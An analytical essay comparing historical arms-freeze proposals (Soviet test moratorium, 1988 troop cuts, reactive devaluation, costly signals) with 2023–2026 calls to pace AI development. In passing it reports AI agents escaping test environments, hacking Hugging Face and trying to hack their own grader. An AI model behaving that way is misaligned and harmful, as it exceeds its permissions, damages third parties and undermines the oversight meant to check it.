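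This advantage was temporary. The larger Soviet land-based missiles could carry more warheads, and the Soviet Union started deploying versions with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s. Between 1972 and 1979, the number of Soviet warheads doubled, while the American number grew by about 60 percent. Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate the freeze, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world of missiles with multiple warheads would mean.

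## Can a leader tell a sincere offer from a tactical one?

The three views of who proposes freezes also differ on how much an offer reveals. If trailing powers propose freezes mainly to slow the leader, the leader should treat each offer as a warning. If money, politics and fear explain most offers, an offer reveals much less about who is ahead, and the proposer may well be sincere. The proposer's motive matters most when the leader could not detect a violation in time to respond. If the leader could, a tactical offer that binds both sides may be as useful as a sincere one.

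### Reactive devaluation

People tend to rate an offer lower because a rival made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named this tendency reactive devaluation in the 1980s, and Ross discusses it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). In an early experiment, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers, changing only who had supposedly proposed it. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent of people thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

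If we treat the percentages as one person's confidence, someone whose confidence falls from 80 to 44 percent on hearing Gorbachev's name is assuming that he would be about five times as likely to propose the plan if it favored the Soviet Union as if it did not. That is a strong assumption to make about a rival, but not an absurd one. The experiment therefore shows that the author's name matters a lot, but not how much of the effect is a mistake.

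Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same pattern in a conflict that affected the participants directly. In their first study, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

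The first study is better evidence of a mistake than the American survey, because the plan really came from the participants' own government. Participants who rated it lower because they thought it was Palestinian were mistaken, though reasonably so given what the researchers had told them. Maoz and colleagues also found that political views mattered as well as nationality. Jewish hawks, like Arab participants, thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, while Jewish doves did not. A third study looked at whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. This seems a likely problem for freezes, where a phrase such as "existing forces" can cover more or fewer weapons.

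People's opinion of an offer can depend on how the rival responds as well as on who proposed it. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction to a Concession on Its Evaluation in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, Israeli Jews read about an offer from their own side. Their opinion of it depended partly on whether they were told that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it.

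All these participants were ordinary citizens who read short descriptions. A government has specialists who can study each clause, so it should depend less on knowing who proposed the text to understand it. But it has another reason to care who made the offer, because a rival knows things about its own programs that outsiders don't. Stalin, for example, knew in 1946 that he was building a bomb. Kaiser Wilhelm II undoubtedly disliked the Tsar's 1898 offer partly because it came from Russia, but he was still right that Russia was worried about money.

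A government could have some analysts rate an offer without knowing who made it, and tell others that it came from the rival. If the second group rates it much lower, that group should be able to say what the rival might know that would make the deal worse than it looks. If they can't, the difference is probably due to prejudice.

### Costly signals

A sincere government can try to overcome suspicion by doing something that an insincere one would be unwilling to do. Kydd (2000) models these "costly signals" between states that do not trust each other. Its main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

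A simplified version shows why the size of the cost matters. Suppose a gesture costs the sender C and has a probability q of persuading the other side to cooperate. A sincere government would gain S from that cooperation, and an insincere one, which plans to exploit it, would gain I. Only the sincere government makes the gesture when

qI < C < qS

Suppose a sincere government would gain 100 from its rival's cooperation, an insincere one would gain 40, and a gesture has a 50 percent chance of securing that cooperation. Both kinds of government would give up 10 to make the gesture, so doing so wouldn't show which kind had made it. Only a sincere government would give up 30, and neither would give up 60. If the rival grows so suspicious that the chance falls to 20 percent, even a sincere government will give up no more than 20, so it won't make the gesture that requires 30. Reactive devaluation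 can thus discourage the offers that would have been most informative. This test fails altogether if an insincere government would gain more from cooperation than a sincere one, because it would then give up at least as much to get it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, and the results strongly supported at least part of it. But laboratory players do not risk an invasion if they trust the wrong person. They also usually know how much the other player gives up by making a gesture, while governments often have to guess.

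Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that a gesture has to put the leaders themselves at risk to be convincing. In this account, American officials believed Soviet gestures that endangered Soviet leaders' own positions, for instance by offending the army. Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and judged that American officials understood the intended message in five. Even then, they often did not change their minds about what the Soviet Union ultimately wanted.

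### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The idea of a Soviet test moratorium came at least partly from Americans. In 1984 a private research center proposed a worldwide nuclear test ban to Reagan. A State Department official replied on 31 December that the United States favored a ban in the long term but doubted that anyone could verify it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the center then suggested a moratorium to Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, on 18 January 1985.

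Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 28 July that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January, and longer if the United States stopped too. He announced the halt publicly almost at once.

In a draft reply in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)*, White House officials had Reagan complain that the Soviet announcement seemed more suited to propaganda than to serious negotiation. The draft noted that it had come after "an apparent acceleration and completion" of the Soviet Union's essential tests for the year. In another version, in *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, the officials mentioned only an acceleration. The difference matters because a country that has finished its tests gives up very little by stopping for five months.

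Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, also prepared a memorandum for the president. In it he called the moratorium unacceptable but recommended private talks about verification, noting that the American position would look stronger in public if Gorbachev refused to talk. Matlock apparently wanted progress and also saw a tactical benefit in asking for it, so an offer with a tactical purpose may have other purposes too.

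Reagan said publicly that the United States lagged behind the Soviet Union in perfecting advanced weapons and would join a permanent ban only after catching up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. He invited Soviet observers to watch a test in Nevada, but Moscow did not accept (Papers Past, 1985). By his own account, then, the trailing side was refusing a freeze.

Gorbachev kept extending the halt. In January 1986 he also proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, which surprised the Reagan administration. According to the National Security Archive, officials debated the plan for more than a month before Reagan responded, and he answered only its first part. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August, American government analysts wrote in a report held by the Reagan Library that he seemed to be speaking mainly to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

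The administration still objected that it could not verify a halt. But the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported that officials also wanted to continue some tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. This suggests they would have refused even a perfectly verifiable halt.

The Soviet moratorium became stronger evidence of sincerity the longer it lasted. The Soviet Union held no nuclear tests for 19 months, until February 1987, while the United States held more than 20. In July 1986 the Soviet government also let scientists from an American environmental group set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. An insincere government could easily have stopped testing for the first five months, but it would have had less reason to continue for another year while its rival kept testing.

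The United States never joined Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, but its later policy suggests that it came to take Soviet interest in test limits more seriously. In the summer of 1985 the State Department drafted a proposal for Soviet and American technicians to visit each other's test sites and develop better ways of measuring explosions. The two countries did something very similar in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Gorbachev had wanted a complete halt but got agreement on the narrower steps the Americans preferred.

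### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw some 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and give up 10,000 tanks across Europe. Bowen writes that the cuts were 20 percent larger than the most the West had ever asked for in talks on conventional forces.

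American intelligence had not expected Gorbachev to announce a cut of 500,000 troops. Two weeks earlier, analysts had predicted that the Soviets would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts, according to the National Security Archive (2018). They thought that if the Soviets did announce cuts of their own, they might really be reorganizing their forces to fight better. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was testifying to senators as Gorbachev spoke, and dismissed a story about very large cuts as "totally unfounded". After the news arrived, he admitted that if his office had predicted such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy."

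Gorbachev's private remarks suggest both sincerity and need. He wanted the speech to mark the end of the Cold War. He also told the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military. If the public learned this, he said, his new foreign policy would "go to hell". He did not tell the whole Politburo how large the cuts would be, partly because he expected the army to object.

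The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, said he needed time to review American policy. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, said Gorbachev was interested in making trouble within the Western alliance and probably thought a "peace offensive" was the best way to do it. According to an intelligence estimate that April, some analysts thought the Soviet Union wanted a rest before competing again, while others thought it had fundamentally changed its view of its interests.

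By October, American intelligence had confirmed that the withdrawals were going ahead as Gorbachev had promised and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. But analysts added that most of what the Soviets were doing "makes military sense". Bush's view softened after he met Gorbachev at Malta in December. By then, the Berlin Wall had fallen and Moscow had not used force to save its allies.

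The National Security Archive concludes that the analysts who saw a lasting change were right, and that Bush's delay lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. This seems right about Gorbachev's intentions. But Bowen documents that Bush and Scowcroft also worried that Gorbachev was taking such large political risks that hardliners would remove him and reverse his policies. Hardliners tried and failed to overthrow him in August 1991. The risks that made Gorbachev's signal convincing also made it less certain that he would stay in power to keep his promises. A leader might well conclude that this is a reason to move faster and get the promises into a treaty while that is still possible.

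### Four checks and how they can mislead

A government could check whether an offer limits the proposer's own strengths, whether the proposer has just finished its own program, whether the proposer accepts inspection, and whether the proposer has acted first. The table applies these checks to six offers.

| Offer | Limits the proposer's strengths? | Proposer had just finished its program? | Accepts inspection? | Proposer acted first? |
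|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ban on atomic bombs, 1946 | No | No | Not at first | No |
| Churchill's naval holiday, 1913 | Yes | No | Not offered, but ships were hard to hide | No |
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Partly | Yes, according to American officials | Not at first | Yes |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Yes | No | Not offered, but easy to observe | Yes |
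| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Partly | It had little left to test | Not offered, but tests leave debris | Yes |

The Soviet troop cuts are the best candidate for a sincere offer, since Western Europe feared the size of the Soviet army most. But a state may give up a strength it no longer values. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a cut that would bring Soviet forces down to about 2.4 million. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, concluded that Khrushchev meant to rely on missiles and have the army compete less with the civilian economy. Bowen judges that Dulles was right. The Eisenhower administration believed the cut was real but kept worrying about Soviet missiles.

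This check can also lead a government to reject useful offers. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States tried to limit Soviet advantages in numbers while leaving its own high technology unrestricted, and that it continued to do so under Reagan and Bush. If Moscow had insisted on this check, it would have had to reject most American proposals, including some that reduced the danger to both sides.

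Timing is a weaker guide to sincerity. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States each ran a series of nuclear tests before stopping. Any government that expects a freeze has a reason to finish what it can first, whether or not it intends to comply. Generals may also agree to stop only once they have what they need, so a sincere leader may be able to offer a freeze only at the end of a program. An offer made in the middle of a program isn't necessarily more sincere, and Stalin's in 1946 was not.

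Refusing inspection suggests insincerity when nobody could detect cheating without it, but a government may have other reasons to refuse, such as Khrushchev's fear of revealing Soviet weakness. The American invitation that Moscow declined in 1985 was also an odd test of sincerity, since it asked the Soviets to watch a nuclear explosion when they were trying to stop such explosions. An insincere government can also safely offer very intrusive inspections if it expects its rival to refuse them.

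Acting first is probably the best of the four checks, because a government that acts gives something up even if its rival does nothing. However, what it gives up may be small or easy to take back. Khrushchev, for example, suspended his troop cuts in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. A first step is also easier for a leading power than for a trailing one. A trailing power that will not stop alone may be sincere but afraid of falling further behind, and one that does not yet have the weapon may have nothing to give up.

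## Who has called for slowing or pausing AI, and where they stood

If trailing powers tend to propose freezes, calls to slow AI should come from companies and countries losing ground to the leader. If leaders tend to propose them, the calls should come from leaders who expect their lead to shrink, on terms that preserve it. If money, politics and fear matter more than rank, the calls should follow accidents, alarming research and public pressure, and competitors of very different standing should make them at about the same time.

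Both companies and countries can lead or trail in AI. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, while the United States competes with China. A slowdown limited to American companies could help a weaker American company catch up with Anthropic, but it would also help Chinese developers catch up with all the American companies. Companies and governments have also asked for different things.

### How far apart the competitors are

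In November 2026, Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong, 2026). Amodei has an interest in how people see the race, but his estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. Anthropic was ahead of the other companies that month. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

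It is harder to say whether these gaps are growing, because an average over several years hides any trend and the answer may depend on whether the gaps are measured in time or in capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the length of the tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. At the old rate, a developer seven months behind the leader could handle tasks half as long as the leader could, but at the new rate only 30 percent as long. Chinese developers could therefore stay the same number of months behind while their models fall further behind in capability.

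AI also helps build the next AI, which could favor whoever has the best model. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If rivals get similar models within months, everyone speeds up and the gaps may not change much, but a leader that keeps its best model to itself may pull away. That leader would have little to gain from a freeze, so it is hard to tell what Anthropic stood to gain from its own proposals.

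The table lists the main calls and where each proposer stood.

| Date | Proposer | Standing at the time | Direction of the gap | What the proposer asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories, including Elon Musk | No frontier model | Musk was about to enter the race | A six-month halt to training above the level of GPT-4 |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | No frontier model | Not in the race | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
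| June 2026 | Anthropic | At or near the front | Unclear | An option to slow or pause, if labs in several countries do the same |
| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Mostly at leading companies | Mixed | Government help in developing tools to slow AI |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | At the front, in the leading country | Unclear | Slower improvement, in three steps |
| November 2026 | Britain | Far behind the United States and China | Not competing at the frontier | A commitment to human control |
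| December 2026 | Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project | No frontier model | Not in the race | A pause in AI research, then talks with China |

### Outsiders call for a halt, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute did not build AI models, and neither did most of the people who signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Elon Musk signed it, as Grech (2026) recalls in *Dario Is Right*, but he had registered an AI company in Nevada earlier that month. He announced the company as xAI in July 2023, less than four months after the letter.

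Of everything in the AI record, Musk's signature best fits the idea that trailing parties propose freezes. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, the strongest model then available, and Musk had no model. A six-month ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI but left a newcomer free to build anything up to that level. Musk's company, xAI, released its first model that November, and it was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have held the company back. However, Musk had been warning about the dangers of AI since at least 2014, long before he had a rival to slow down. He also supported Amodei's proposal in September 2026, when xAI had its own models and more to give up.

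Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown when the company was ahead. In March 2023 Anthropic had only just released its first Claude model and was behind OpenAI, so a pause could have helped it too. But Amodei writes that pausing made little sense then, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He says the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

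In 2025 the most prominent calls again came from outside the leading companies, and they went further than before. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published in October, called for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. In arms control terms, this was like a ban on a new type of weapon rather than a freeze, since developers could have kept improving their models up to some point short of superintelligence.

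Researchers in the United States also drafted a treaty that year to prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. They acknowledged that the treaty would give up their country's technological lead, deprive people of useful AI and risk exposing secrets through inspections, but they thought racing was more dangerous. They were clearly not trying to lock in their country's lead, and they had no AI company that a halt would have helped to catch up, so fear explains their proposal much better than their position in the race does.

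### The leading companies join in, June and July 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. It said this had not happened yet but could come before most institutions were ready. Its researchers thought progress was unlikely to stall by itself, though that would give governments the most time to adapt.

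According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic favored a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms. This condition made the offer fairly safe for Anthropic, which would keep its place if every leading lab stopped and could keep working if an important one refused. Winston Churchill's proposed naval holiday was safe for Britain in much the same way. Anthropic's terms would suit a company that mainly wanted to protect its lead, but also one that was sincerely worried and did not want to hand the lead to a less careful rival.

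On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

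The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz soon counted 1,224 names and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI.

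Employees of Google and Meta signed too, so the statement had support at companies of quite different rank. But its request was much milder than those of earlier years. Outsiders had asked for a six-month halt or an outright ban, while the people who would have had to stop their own work asked for the tools to do so later. This may be because people ask for less when they would have to give up more, or because people inside the companies thought AI was less dangerous than outsiders did.

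### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

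The essay sets out a plan in three steps, which Amodei said did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes this difficult.
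3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps would directly slow anyone down, but they depend on the first, because without it a company could promise to slow down and continue in private. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). American companies may well accept this from an evaluator they trust. A Chinese lab seems much less likely to give an American such access, or an American lab to give it to a Chinese evaluator, because an inspector who sees that much could also learn how to copy the model.

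Amodei hoped that a slowdown might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Unless China slows down too, this is hard to reconcile with his claim that the United States can pace development without losing its lead. If Chinese developers kept their pace, each month of American delay would shorten that lead by about a month. A one-year delay would erase even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would leave the United States a year behind. In practice the lead might shrink more slowly, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

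Amodei therefore wanted to hold China back at the same time. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Amodei also supported three bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

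Between countries, the plan looks much like one a leader would propose to protect its position. The United States would slow down a little, China would be asked to do the same, and the chip restrictions would make it harder for China to catch up in the meantime, an aim Amodei was open about.

Between companies, the plan seems less favorable to the leader. In the second essay, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. This would probably restrict the company with the best model most, because it has the most to gain from using that model. A trailing company could use the time to catch up. But evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost money, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture,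 which means shaping rules to suit itself.

Anthropic's rivals broadly agreed with the essay rather than treating it as a trick. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Musk, whose company is now called SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

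Statements of this kind require little of the people who make them, and Grech remarks that Musk gave up nothing with his three words. OpenAI did more to support its position. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would work toward international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that the safety measures involved had significant costs. In late September, Fortune reported in a headline that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure environment.

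The timing is probably the best evidence on motives. Anthropic's rise might explain why Amodei came to favor a slowdown between 2023 and 2026, but it cannot explain why OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk all supported one in the same few months. They held different positions in the race, and each might have expected to gain or lose from a slowdown. But they all faced the same situation, in which AI had started to speed up its own development and one of the leading companies had just had a serious accident.

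### The developers that stayed out, and the subscribers' lawsuit

Meta was the most prominent American developer that did not join. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faced "significant liability" if it did not. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months over safety and security, and stressed that it had done so without asking its rivals to go first.

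Neither Meta's nor SpaceXAI's models are among the strongest. Musk supported Amodei's proposal and Zuckerberg rejected it, so being behind does not predict what a company will say. However, Zuckerberg did say that companies should devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. This might slow the leaders without Meta having to sign anything, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have less computing power for building their next models if they followed his advice.

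Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, so slower development could reduce its sales, whichever company or country was in the lead.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay.

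Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the employees' statement in July. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Constantin (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that this objection is close to Zuckerberg's argument for staying out.

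The lawsuit suggests another possible financial motive for the calls. Companies that compete by improving their products spend heavily to keep up with each other. If they all agreed to improve more slowly, each could save money while charging customers the same price, and both leaders and followers might gain. Past arms freezes offered governments a similar saving.

But companies planning such a scheme would be unlikely to announce it. Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman's reply may help the plaintiffs more, because he said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Even so, the executives did not publicly specify a rate of progress or a date, so it is unclear what they would have agreed to.

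### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his second essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and usually the most expensive. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

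A developer that slows down alone shrinks its lead, so wanting to keep that lead does not explain this step. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, which is why Amodei called it "very substantial."

The delay may barely slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers would continue their other work, so most of the six weeks would not be lost. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late even if the delay hardly slows its research.

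Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. This could matter more, even though it sounds like a smaller sacrifice, because the delay would recur with every model. Lifland's group estimates that if the rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

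A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a larger sacrifice than the delay. Anthropic may make up some of the loss through recruiting. Amodei writes that many people have joined the company because of its responsible practices, and that other companies take an interest in a practice once they lose recruits over it. The delay is therefore a more convincing sign of sincerity than the June offer, but an insincere company could also have chosen it.

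Lifland thinks Amodei asks for far too little. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he relies much less on an agreement with China. They disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take, and their disagreement has little to do with who is ahead.

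### What governments have asked for

Neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose rank matters most, has proposed a freeze on AI. President Trump rejected the pacing idea within days of Amodei's first essay, and China's foreign ministry rejected the essay too, though each government had its own reasons. The view that trailing powers propose freezes would lead us to expect a proposal from China, at least if it thought the United States was increasing its lead.

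The White House has taken smaller steps. Amodei credits it with establishing a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, and says its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. A hotline may help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

Britain has asked for more, but still not for a freeze. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks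 and beneficial use.

Calls for human control differ from calls to slow down, though people can easily confuse them. A country could keep people in charge of every important decision and still train more powerful models each month. A freeze would not guarantee control either, because it would have left in place the agents that hacked Hugging Face. The two calls overlap only where developers cannot keep control of a stronger model and so have to wait. The compact would include a conditional moratorium if its countries agreed to halt training in that situation, but Burnham has not proposed one.

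Britain also fits poorly with the expectation that trailing countries will ask for a halt. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and no British-owned company competes with the leading American and Chinese developers. A freeze would not help Britain catch up, since Britain would still have no frontier model of its own when the freeze ended. It would also delay useful products that British companies and public services buy from abroad. Rules on disclosure and independent checks would give Britain more information about systems it depends on but does not build.

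## How Washington and Beijing have read calls to slow AI

Dario Amodei published his call to pace AI on Saturday, 12 September 2026. By the following Wednesday, the speaker of the US House of Representatives had warned that a halt would end the US lead over China, and experts quoted in a Chinese state newspaper had said that American companies wanted a slowdown to keep that lead. The speaker and the experts could both be right only if they meant different slowdowns.

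### Beijing's answer

On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the calls to slow down and mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied briefly that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive" development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026).

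Guo did not name Amodei, mention chips or say whether China would slow down. Journalists, including Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, took his answer as a refusal. That is the natural reading, but Guo's wording left his government free to take up the idea later in another form. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), published for English readers by the state news agency Xinhua, described Amodei's proposal as a response to fears of misuse and left out his warning about China and his support for export controls.

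The state-run Global Times was more direct. It had already dismissed Amodei's essay in an editorial on 13 September, according to ABC News. Three days later it published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted several Chinese experts. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, said that a company which is ahead and finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that the fast improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet bought them an overwhelming advantage.

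This reading depends on the American lead shrinking, and Qi offers two pieces of evidence that it is. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. JPMorgan analysts wrote that several free-to-download Chinese models released that summer came close to the American frontier, but that the United States still led in capability.

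Ma then predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This weakens Ma's first point. If American companies don't slow down, pacing can protect their lead only if China slows down alone, which nobody expected it to do. That leaves the chip restrictions, the part of Amodei's plan that doesn't need China's cooperation, to protect the lead.

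### How chip controls strengthened the suspicion

Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. He also wanted US action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and reports that some analysts already saw the chip controls as a slowdown forced on China alone. To Beijing, it could look as if the United States had been slowing China down for years without its consent, and an American executive now wanted China to slow down further voluntarily.

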